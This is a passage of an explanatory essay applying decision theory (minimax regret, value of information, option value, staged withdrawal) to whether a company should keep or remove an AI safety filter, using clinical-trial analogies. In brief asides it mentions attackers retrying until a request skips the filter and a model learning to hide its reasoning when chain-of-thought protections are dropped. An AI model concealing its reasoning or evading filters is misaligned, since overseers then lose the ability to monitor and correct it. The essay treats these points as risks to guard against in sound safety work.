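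Filtering only part of the traffic is also a poor idea if one successful misuse does nearly all the damage. Once somebody has obtained working instructions for a weapon, it makes little difference that the filter covered two-thirds of the traffic. The calculation assumes that filtering half the requests gives half the benefit, which is reasonable for 500-dollar harms but not for harms like this.

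Some mitigations, such as removing weapons information from training data, can't be split without producing a second version of the model.

People may also object that applying the mitigation to only some requests treats people unequally. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) considers the possibility that a society might want to treat similar people alike for its own sake. The objection is strongest if the split leaves identifiable people less protected than others. It is weaker if the victims are strangers equally exposed to harm from both groups of requests. A split can also show the company which option works better, which may justify some temporary inequality.

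### Manski's case against significance tests

Manski wants these ideas to replace significance tests in medicine. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) uses the example of an early trial of two antiviral drugs, lopinavir and ritonavir, for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The 95% interval ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more. The researchers concluded they had observed no benefit, and US treatment guidelines cited the lack of statistical significance.

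Manski thinks a doctor could reasonably have seen the result as suggestive evidence for the drugs. Requiring statistical significance favours standard care, which makes some sense if standard care works well, but in early 2020 doctors were still working out how to treat the disease. Manski adds in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that such deference can stop a society from learning the value of new options. A much larger British trial later in 2020 found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. That finding doesn't justify the earlier inference, because the first trial couldn't have shown it, but later trials often fail to confirm suggestive results.

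His alternative is statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Before seeing the data, one chooses a rule that assigns an action to every result the test might give. One then works out how well the rule would do on average in each possible state. With two options, the rule's regret in a state is

regret = probability of choosing the worse option × loss from choosing it

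Manski objects that the theory of significance tests gives no reason for the usual error rates and ignores how much each error costs.

The company can compare two rules for its test with 400 prompts per arm. If it keeps the filter only after a significant result, its largest average regret is about $5 million a month. This happens when the filter's true effect is to cut harm by about 1.9 points, because the test would miss that effect about 60% of the time. If the company keeps the filter whenever the measured reduction is above 0.2 points, its largest average regret is about $0.9 million a month. This second rule is a version of what Manski calls the empirical success rule, choosing whatever did better in the trial. The company measured a reduction of 1.0 points, so under this rule it would keep the filter for all its traffic.

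### How large a test needs to be

Manski and Tetenov used this approach in 2016 to argue that many clinical trials are larger than necessary. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015), the working paper behind their article, defines a rule as near-optimal if, in every state, its average result is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best option. The table gives their sample sizes for comparing two success rates with a margin of 1 percentage point.

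| How the trial's results decide the treatment | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| Choose the treatment that did better | 145 |
| Adopt the new treatment only if a one-sided 5% test is significant | 3,488 |
| Adopt the new treatment only if a one-sided 1% test is significant | 7,963 |

A conventional trial designed to detect a 1-point difference with 80% power would need 30,912 patients per arm. As few as 145 can be enough because a small trial often picks the wrong treatment only when the two are nearly equal, and then the mistake does little harm.

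Manski and Tetenov applied the method to a melanoma trial that enrolled 1,939 people and compared removing patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them. The trial's designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, so Manski and Tetenov set the acceptable regret at 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. They also counted lymphedema, a swelling that surgery can cause, as a loss of one-fifth of a patient's welfare. On these assumptions, 488 patients would have been enough.

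By this standard, the company's test was better than it looked. As long as harm rates are around 3%, 400 prompts per arm are enough to keep average regret below $1 million a month in every state, although detecting the break-even effect would take 110,000 prompts per arm. Keeping average regret below $100,000 a month would take about 35,000 per arm.

But this is a standard for making a choice, not for measuring the filter's effect. A company that needs to convince a regulator, or to know how much harm remains, still needs the larger test. The result also assumes that the test prompts resemble real requests. If the test leaves out 5% of requests and the company assumes nothing about them, Manski and Tetenov's formula adds as much as 5 percentage points, or $25 million a month, to the largest regret, however many prompts the team uses. Improving the mix of prompts could then reduce that regret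 far more than adding prompts would.

### Options that change the choice

A common objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose a vendor offers the company a replacement filter. The replacement would gain the company $10 million a month in the state where the current filter backfires and lose it $5 million a month in the state where the current filter works best.

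| | Regret if the current filter works best | Regret if the current filter backfires | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current filter | $0 | $17 million | $17 million |
| Drop it | $15 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Buy the replacement | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |

Without the vendor's offer, the company would have kept its filter. Now it drops the filter and rejects the offer too, although it has learned nothing new about the filter. A defender can say that regret should depend on what the company could have achieved, which the offer changes. But a manager who wants to remove the filter may then be able to do so by adding the right option to the list, even though that option will itself be rejected. Maxmin and expected value don't have this problem.

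### The ends of the interval

All three rules use only the most extreme outcomes, so the choice of what to count as possible matters a great deal.

| What the company counts as possible | Net effect (points) | Share to filter under minimax regret | Choice if it can't split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% interval | −1.0 to +2.6 | 72% | Keep |
| The 95% interval | −1.4 to +3.0 | 68% | Keep |
| The 99% interval | −2.0 to +3.6 | 64% | Keep |
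| The 95% interval, but the filter can't raise harm | −0.2 to +3.0 | 94% | Keep |
| The 95% interval, but the filter could raise harm by 4 points | −4.2 to +3.0 | 42% | Drop |

The confidence level matters little here compared with judgements about whether and how badly the filter could backfire. An engineer who can imagine a bad enough failure can get the filter removed without showing that the failure is likely. Manski answers that the list of possible states should be credible and should combine the data with well-supported assumptions. This is good advice, but leaving a state off the list because it seems too far-fetched is close to giving it a probability of zero.

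### Changing course after the coin lands

People who use a set of priors can also disagree with their own earlier plans. The player who tosses a coin to choose a colour in urn B has a bet worth $50 under every prior. Once the coin lands, heads or tails, they have an ordinary bet on one colour, and its lowest expected win across the priors is $0. A player who would have paid $40 for the bet before the toss would sell it for $1 afterwards, even though they knew beforehand that this would happen.

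A company could likewise approve a plan for testing a filter and then want to abandon the plan whatever the result. It can avoid this reversal by following Wald's method of choosing the whole plan in advance and sticking to it. It must then be willing to take a step that its own rule would reject if applied again after the result.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would say that the company can't really avoid probabilities. If the filter will either gain $15 million a month or lose $7 million, keeping it makes sense on average only if the chance of the gain is above 32%. Someone who keeps the filter is acting as if they believed the chance is that high, and they would do better to ask whether they do believe it, using whatever they know about similar filters.

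Ignoring prior knowledge about filters' effects can lead to worse decisions. If half of all filters cut harm by 1 point and half do nothing, the empirical success rule with 400 prompts per arm does worse than keeping every filter. Minimax regret protects the company in states that such a prior rules out, but leads to worse decisions in the states that are common.

Manski accepts Bayesian methods when there is a credible basis for the prior, but objects to inventing a prior when there isn't. He quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can be rational in a weak sense and still be "terrible in a practical sense" if the prior is inappropriate. He also concedes that his own approach can show only that a choice is reasonable, not that it is the best.

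The dispute matters less if the company has good records of earlier filters, and the company needs none of these rules if every plausible prior leads to the same decision. Minimax regret is most useful when plausible priors lead to different decisions and nobody can say which prior deserves more weight. It is a better default than maxmin for ordinary filters, because a company using maxmin would reject almost all of them.

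### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with ambiguity through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under a well-known weak form, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

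This means that the company shouldn't drop a filter against serious harm just because a small test found no significant difference. Few people who understand the test would disagree. But the principle applies only to cost-effective measures, so the company still has to estimate whether the filter is cost-effective.

A strong form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, comes close to this by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

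Sunstein, who recommended the break-even method to regulators, objects that the strong form can forbid every option. Dropping the company's filter might allow 32,000 more harmful answers a month, and keeping it might cause 12,000 more. Nobody has shown that either choice is safe. The company could apply the principle only to changes, but the answer would then depend on whether the filter is already running. It could guard against the larger of the two harms, which amounts to comparing regrets. Or it could stop its system from answering risky requests at all. That would avoid both harms, but people with legitimate questions would lose a source of help, and some might be harmed as a result.

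The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower version, based on conditions that John Rawls set out for worst-case reasoning. It applies when people can't assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose any other option. A filter against $500 harms doesn't meet these conditions, because the company cares about gaining $15 million a month and could survive losing $7 million. A filter against help with biological weapons comes much closer. Even then, keeping the filter is the cautious option only if there is good reason to think it would work against the people most likely to build such a weapon.

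## Testing further and withdrawing in stages

A company that is unsure about its filter can also pay for more evidence before deciding. The value of that evidence depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much the change would save.

### The value of knowing the answer

Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa worked out the theory of value of information in books published in 1959 and 1961, and Ronald Howard introduced it to engineers in a 1966 paper. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the two main quantities. The expected value of perfect information is the expected benefit of learning the unknowns exactly. The expected value of sample information is the expected benefit of collecting a particular set of data. Perfect information is unattainable, but its expected value is an upper limit on what any test can be worth.

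After the first test, the sceptical engineer expects the filter to achieve a reduction of 0.17 points, just below the break-even effect of 0.2, and would drop it. That decision has a 47% chance of being wrong. When it is wrong, the true effect exceeds break-even by about 0.35 points on average, so knowing the true effect before deciding would be worth 47% of 0.35, or about 0.17 points.

The optimist expects 1.27 points and would keep the filter. This has a 7% chance of being a mistake, and if it is one, the average size of the mistake is about 0.33 points. Knowing the truth is therefore worth only about 0.02 points to the optimist.

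For a belief that follows a bell curve, Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives the formula

value of perfect information = σ × [φ(c) − c × Φ(−c)]

c = distance between the estimate and break-even ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the belief, φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and Φ(−c) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of −c.

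| | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reduction (points) | 0.17 | 1.27 |
| Standard deviation, σ (points) | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Distance from break-even, c | 0.06 | 1.45 |
| Value of perfect information (points) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same in dollars per month | $840,000 | $120,000 |

(A reduction of 1 point prevents 10,000 harmful answers a month, worth 5 million dollars.)

The optimist is less certain about the filter's effect than the sceptic, but has much less to gain from learning it. Uncertainty is a reason to test only if the effect could plausibly lie on either side of break-even. For a given amount of uncertainty, information is most valuable when the estimate is exactly at break-even.

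A test can make the next one more valuable. Before the first test, perfect information was worth about 580,000 dollars a month to the sceptic. The test slightly reduced the sceptic's uncertainty but moved the estimate closer to break-even, which raised the value of perfect information to 840,000 dollars a month.

Information is also worth more when the stakes are higher. If each harmful answer cost 50,000 dollars, the sceptic would keep the filter but still see a 36% chance that it does more harm than good. Perfect information would then be worth about 55 million dollars a month.

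### The value of a real test

In Bickel's example, an oil company is considering drilling a well. It expects a profit of $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so it has a 31% chance of losing money. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value.

Perfect information would be worth almost 4 million dollars. To value an imperfect test, Bickel multiplies σ in the formula by the correlation. For a company that doesn't mind risk, the survey is then worth about 830,000 dollars, though it costs 2 million. A survey with a correlation 25% higher would be worth 80% more. Bickel therefore rejects the argument that the company should buy the survey because perfect information is worth more than the survey's price, and the argument that a survey half as good as perfect information must be worth half as much.

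The next table gives the value of a further test of the filter, using new prompts and the same formula.

| Further prompts per arm | Value to the sceptic, per month | Value to the optimist, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $280,000 | $3,000 |
| 3,800 | $640,000 | $75,000 |
| 110,000 | $830,000 | $119,000 |

Repeating the original test would be nearly worthless to the optimist, because it is very unlikely to produce a result bad enough to change the decision. A test with 3,800 prompts per arm could produce such a result. If it costs 100,000 dollars, it pays for itself within a week for the sceptic and within six weeks for the optimist. Both engineers should therefore want this test if the decision will stand for a year, even though they disagree about the filter.

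The largest test is poor value unless it is cheap. It uses 29 times as many prompts as the middle test and is worth 190,000 dollars a month more to the sceptic and 44,000 dollars a month more to the optimist.

These values depend on beliefs that may be wrong. An engineer who is almost certain that the filter cuts harm by 1.5 points will calculate that further testing is worth nothing, so overconfident people will test too little. The company can guard against this by repeating the calculation with the beliefs of someone who disagrees. The table also assumes that the new prompts resemble real attacks.

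### When waiting has a value of its own

The filter has to be on or off while a test runs. That choice matters most when one of the options can't be undone.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed this problem in 1974. Their example was a piece of wild land that someone could develop now or later. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods, where the planner learns the land's true value at the start of the second. The option value of preserving it for now is

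option value = average of the best outcomes − best of the average outcomes

The first term describes a planner who learns the truth before choosing, and the second describes one who commits to whichever choice looks better on average. The first term can't be smaller, because the planner who learns the truth can always make the same choice as the other. Waiting therefore never has a negative option value, although it can have other drawbacks.

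Suppose the sceptic's test with 3,800 prompts per arm takes two months, and the decision matters for a year. If the filter cannot be restored once dropped, a sceptic who drops it now gains nothing from the test. Keeping it for the two months costs an expected 300,000 dollars, but the test result is then worth 640,000 dollars a month for the remaining ten months. The sceptic should therefore keep the filter during the test, even though it looks slightly worse than having no filter. The expected gain from doing so is about 6 million dollars, before subtracting the cost of the test.

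If the company can restore the filter within an hour, the sceptic can drop it during the test without losing anything. Having the filter on or off for those two months then makes an expected difference of only 300,000 dollars.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision, so it gives no extra reason for caution when there is nothing to learn. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. If a filter targets a harm so rare that no test will ever detect its effect, waiting for more data only means choosing whatever is already in place.

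Published estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than valuing the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn more over a year reduced what people would pay by more than three-quarters.

### Filters, training and permanent harm

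A filter outside the model is usually easy to restore, but a measure applied during training is not. If a developer drops a rule that protects the chain of thought and the model learns to hide its reasoning, restoring the rule won't repair that model. The developer would have to retrain it from an earlier stage. It makes sense to test such a change on a small model first, even if the rule's drawbacks seem to slightly outweigh its benefits.

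Including weapons information in training data is often harder to reverse than leaving it out. Experiments with small models suggest that a developer can teach a model the missing material later with moderate effort. But once people have downloaded an open model that contains the information, nobody can recall the model. The value of keeping options open therefore favours filtering an open model's data first and adding material later if the filtering proves harmful.

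A filter that takes an hour to restore can also guard against irreversible harm. If someone obtains working instructions for a weapon during that hour, turning the filter back on doesn't help. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where spending on controls is hard to recover, but so is the warming that happens during a delay. In such cases, a team has to compare the two losses and can't assume that waiting is safer.

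### Keeping research possible

Health services have built these ideas into a checklist. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, replace the choice between approving and rejecting a treatment with four options: approve it, approve it while research continues, allow it only within research, or reject it. Their seven questions are:

1. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective?
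2. Are there significant costs that nobody could recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Is that research possible with approval, or without it?
5. Will other uncertainties resolve over time?
6. Are the benefits of research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than what it gives up?

Depending on the answers, a health service may limit a treatment to research even though it looks cost-effective, because doctors and patients might refuse to take part in a trial once everyone can get it. Pulse oximeters, for example, became standard, which left hardly anyone for a comparison group. A health service may also approve a treatment that looks like poor value if only widespread use can reveal its long-term effects and the knowledge is worth the expense.

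The same applies to the company's filter. Once other teams have built on it, a clean test without it becomes difficult, so the best time to build an off switch and a log of what the filter would have blocked is before launch.

### Randomized withdrawal

In a randomized withdrawal trial, all patients first take the drug for a while. Researchers then assign some patients at random to continue and the rest to switch to a placebo. If the drug works, the placebo group should get worse. This design suits a measure already in place, and researchers can put patients back on the drug as soon as their condition worsens.

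Jean Kutner and colleagues used a form of randomized withdrawal in 2015 to test whether people near the end of life could safely stop taking statins. Within 60 days, 23.8% of those who stopped had died, compared with 20.3% of those who continued. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 3.5 percentage points fewer deaths to 10.5 more. The trial therefore failed to show that stopping was safe by its own standard, although patients who stopped reported a better quality of life. Doctors may still have to weigh a benefit like this against an uncertain harm after a randomized withdrawal.

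The FDA says in its guidance on selecting patients for trials that taking responders off a drug and then randomizing them is useful only if the drug's effect fades quickly, and unacceptable if withdrawal would be dangerous. A filter's effect can fade slowly, because attackers it deterred months ago may take weeks to discover that it has gone. A short withdrawal could therefore make the filter look less useful than it is.

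### A small share of traffic

A company can instead leave the filter off for a small, random share of its traffic, often called a holdback, and compare it with the rest. If the company increases the share each month, the test becomes a staged removal. The table assumes true harm rates of 3% without the filter and 2% with it, and that the company can recognise every harmful answer.

| Share of requests without the filter | Requests without it in a month | 95% margin of error for the difference (points) | Extra harmful answers in a month |
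|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | ± 0.34 | 100 |
| 10% | 100,000 | ± 0.11 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | ± 0.06 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | no comparison possible | 10,000 |

One month at 1% would almost certainly reveal a 1-point benefit, and would result in 100 harmful answers instead of 10,000. The second stage is needed to distinguish a filter at break-even from a useless one. The last row is a reason to leave the filter on for 1% of traffic after removing it elsewhere, so that the company notices if the filter starts to matter again. This differs in purpose from the minimax-regret split, which hedges between two outcomes whether or not the company learns anything.

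Using real traffic also avoids the worry that test prompts are unlike real attacks. But somebody has to find the harmful answers, and a judge that misses half of them will also miss about half of the filter's benefit.

When only some requests go through the filter, attackers can keep trying until one skips it, so the company should assign whole accounts to be filtered or unfiltered and keep the assignment secret.

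The ethical problem is more serious, because strangers whom an attacker harms with the system's help never agreed to take part in the test, as patients in a drug trial do. For ordinary 500-dollar harms, a company can limit the test to 1%, compensate victims where it can identify them, and have someone outside the team approve it. It shouldn't run a holdback on a filter against weapons, and it would learn little from one anyway. If the filter targets a harm that occurs once in a million unfiltered requests, a 1% holdback would produce one case about every eight years.

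Often the company can test more safely by letting the system write its answer without the filter, scoring the answer, and then withholding it if the filter would have blocked it. The company learns what the filter stops without anyone outside seeing the dangerous text. This works for text, but not for an agent whose actions have immediate effects. It also can't show what an attacker would have done next with the answer. Anthropic would have learned much more from its eleven months without classifiers on its contractor platforms if it had kept logging what the classifiers would have flagged.

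### Stopping early

A team that checks its results as they arrive can end a test as soon as the answer is clear, but it can't just stop at the first significant result. If a filter has no effect and the team checks five times, each at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once.

In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed remedying this with a stricter threshold at every look. With five looks, the difference has to reach 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. To keep 80% power against a 1-point reduction, the company would plan for up to about 4,700 prompts per arm instead of 3,800. It would stop after about 930 per arm if the measured reduction was at least 1.7 points. At the last look, a reduction of 0.8 points would be enough. Stopping early saves prompts but tends to exaggerate the effect, because the test is more likely to stop when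 noise has inflated the measured reduction.

In a staged removal, the company should be willing to restore the filter on fairly weak signs that harm is rising, but require stronger evidence before moving to the next stage. It will sometimes restore a useless filter, but that does much less harm than removing a useful one.

Testing also needs a control group from the first day. In the first phase of the arrhythmia trial, every patient took an active drug, and the FDA notes that the deaths were difficult to interpret. The follow-up trial of the third drug gave some patients a placebo from the start. In this first phase, 19 patients died on the drug and one died on placebo, and the researchers ended the trial early.

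### Testing where the effect is larger

The FDA also encourages researchers to study patients who are likely to respond. If a drug works in only a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest, a trial in unselected patients needs 16 times as many people as one that enrols only the responsive quarter.

A safety team can get the same advantage by testing the filter alone, on the disguised requests it was built to stop, or with a model that has had no refusal training. A null result under these favourable conditions is much stronger evidence against the filter than one from an ordinary test.

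But we can't assume the effect in the selected group holds for everyone else. The FDA therefore wants some data on the patients left out. It gives the example of carvedilol, a heart drug, whose trials excluded people who couldn't tolerate it during an initial period. The benefit was real, but the drug looked easier to tolerate than it would be for new patients. A team that discards prompts on which its filter crashes would similarly overestimate how reliable the filter is.

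Selective testing can also suggest a better option than keeping or dropping a measure everywhere. About a quarter of breast cancer patients have tumours with a particular marker, and in those patients the drug trastuzumab extended median survival by about five months. Across all patients, the gain would have been less than two months, and the FDA says the drug's damage to the heart might then have made approval hard to justify. If the company's filter helps only with disguised requests, and the company can recognise them, it could run the filter on those requests alone.

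### A removal rule written in advance

The team can settle most of these matters before it sees the next result. The table gives a possible rule for the company's filter.

| What the team writes down | For this filter |
|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 points, the break-even effect |
| Prior | The sceptic's 0.17 points (standard deviation 0.46) and the optimist's 1.27 (0.74) |
| Cost | $1 million a month to run, $500 per harmful answer, $100,000 for the test |
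| Test | 3,800 new prompts per arm, including adaptive attacks, with a known defence as a positive control |
| Decision | Keep the filter if the measured reduction is above 0.22 points. Begin a staged removal if harm is higher with the filter by more than 0.05 points. Otherwise keep it until the review date |
| Review date | Six months later, or sooner if the model or the attacks change |
| Evidence that would reverse a removal | Harm in the unfiltered group is higher by more than 0.2 points, or a serious incident occurs that the filter would have stopped |

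The two thresholds in the decision row come from the engineers' beliefs. Above 0.22 points, both would keep the filter, and below −0.05 both would drop it. In between they would still disagree, but by either engineer's estimate the wrong choice would cost little more than a million dollars a month.

Anyone can calculate that the rule would keep a filter worth 1 point more than 99% of the time but remove a useless one only about 44% of the time. Critics could fairly say that this protects the filter too much. They could ask for a larger test or a default that favors the filter less, but they should ask before the results come in.

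The rule should also say how to score requests that the software rejects, so that they don't count as stopped attacks. Testers can also check whether the agent still acts at all. Where Bounite and Iklassov found clear reductions, the agent used no tool in 35% to 69% of the stopped attacks, which may mean that it had also stopped being useful.

They suggest that an evaluator can prove the plan wasn't changed later by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the claim, the planned analysis and a secret random key, and then revealing the key with the results. A company could publish a hash of its whole removal rule in the same way, without telling attackers which filter it might remove.

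### How such rules have worked

US drug regulation has a version of the review date. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug on preliminary evidence if the maker carries out further studies. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), draft guidance says that the FDA sets the conditions for those studies by the time of approval and the maker reports progress about every 180 days. Failing to pursue the studies with due diligence is a prohibited act.

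Removal can still be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in this way. In the follow-up trial, published in 2019, 11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Defenders replied that these women had been at lower risk than those in the original trial, so the drug had less to prevent. The FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. A rule stating in advance which result, in which patients, would end the approval might have shortened the argument.

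An expiry date reverses the default, because the measure ends unless somebody acts. In 1994, the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years. The criminologist Christopher Koper concluded in a 2004 evaluation that renewing the ban would probably have small effects at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably. People could keep the weapons and magazines they already owned, so any effect would have taken years to appear. The expiry date forced Congress to decide before there was enough evidence to settle much about the ban's effects, and Congress let it expire.

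Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires regular review but has no removal rule of this kind. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and either keep to the mitigations described there or report noteworthy changes. It should also make a strong effort to ensure that lasting changes don't "significantly increase the level of risk". The policy doesn't quantify "significantly" or set a test that a mitigation must fail before Anthropic removes it. However, each report assesses the total remaining risk, which offers some protection against the combined effect of many small removals.

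The policy's history gives a reason not to fix too much in advance. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed often. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. A removal rule can fix the margin and the costs but let the team replace the test with a better one, provided the team records its reason before seeing any results.
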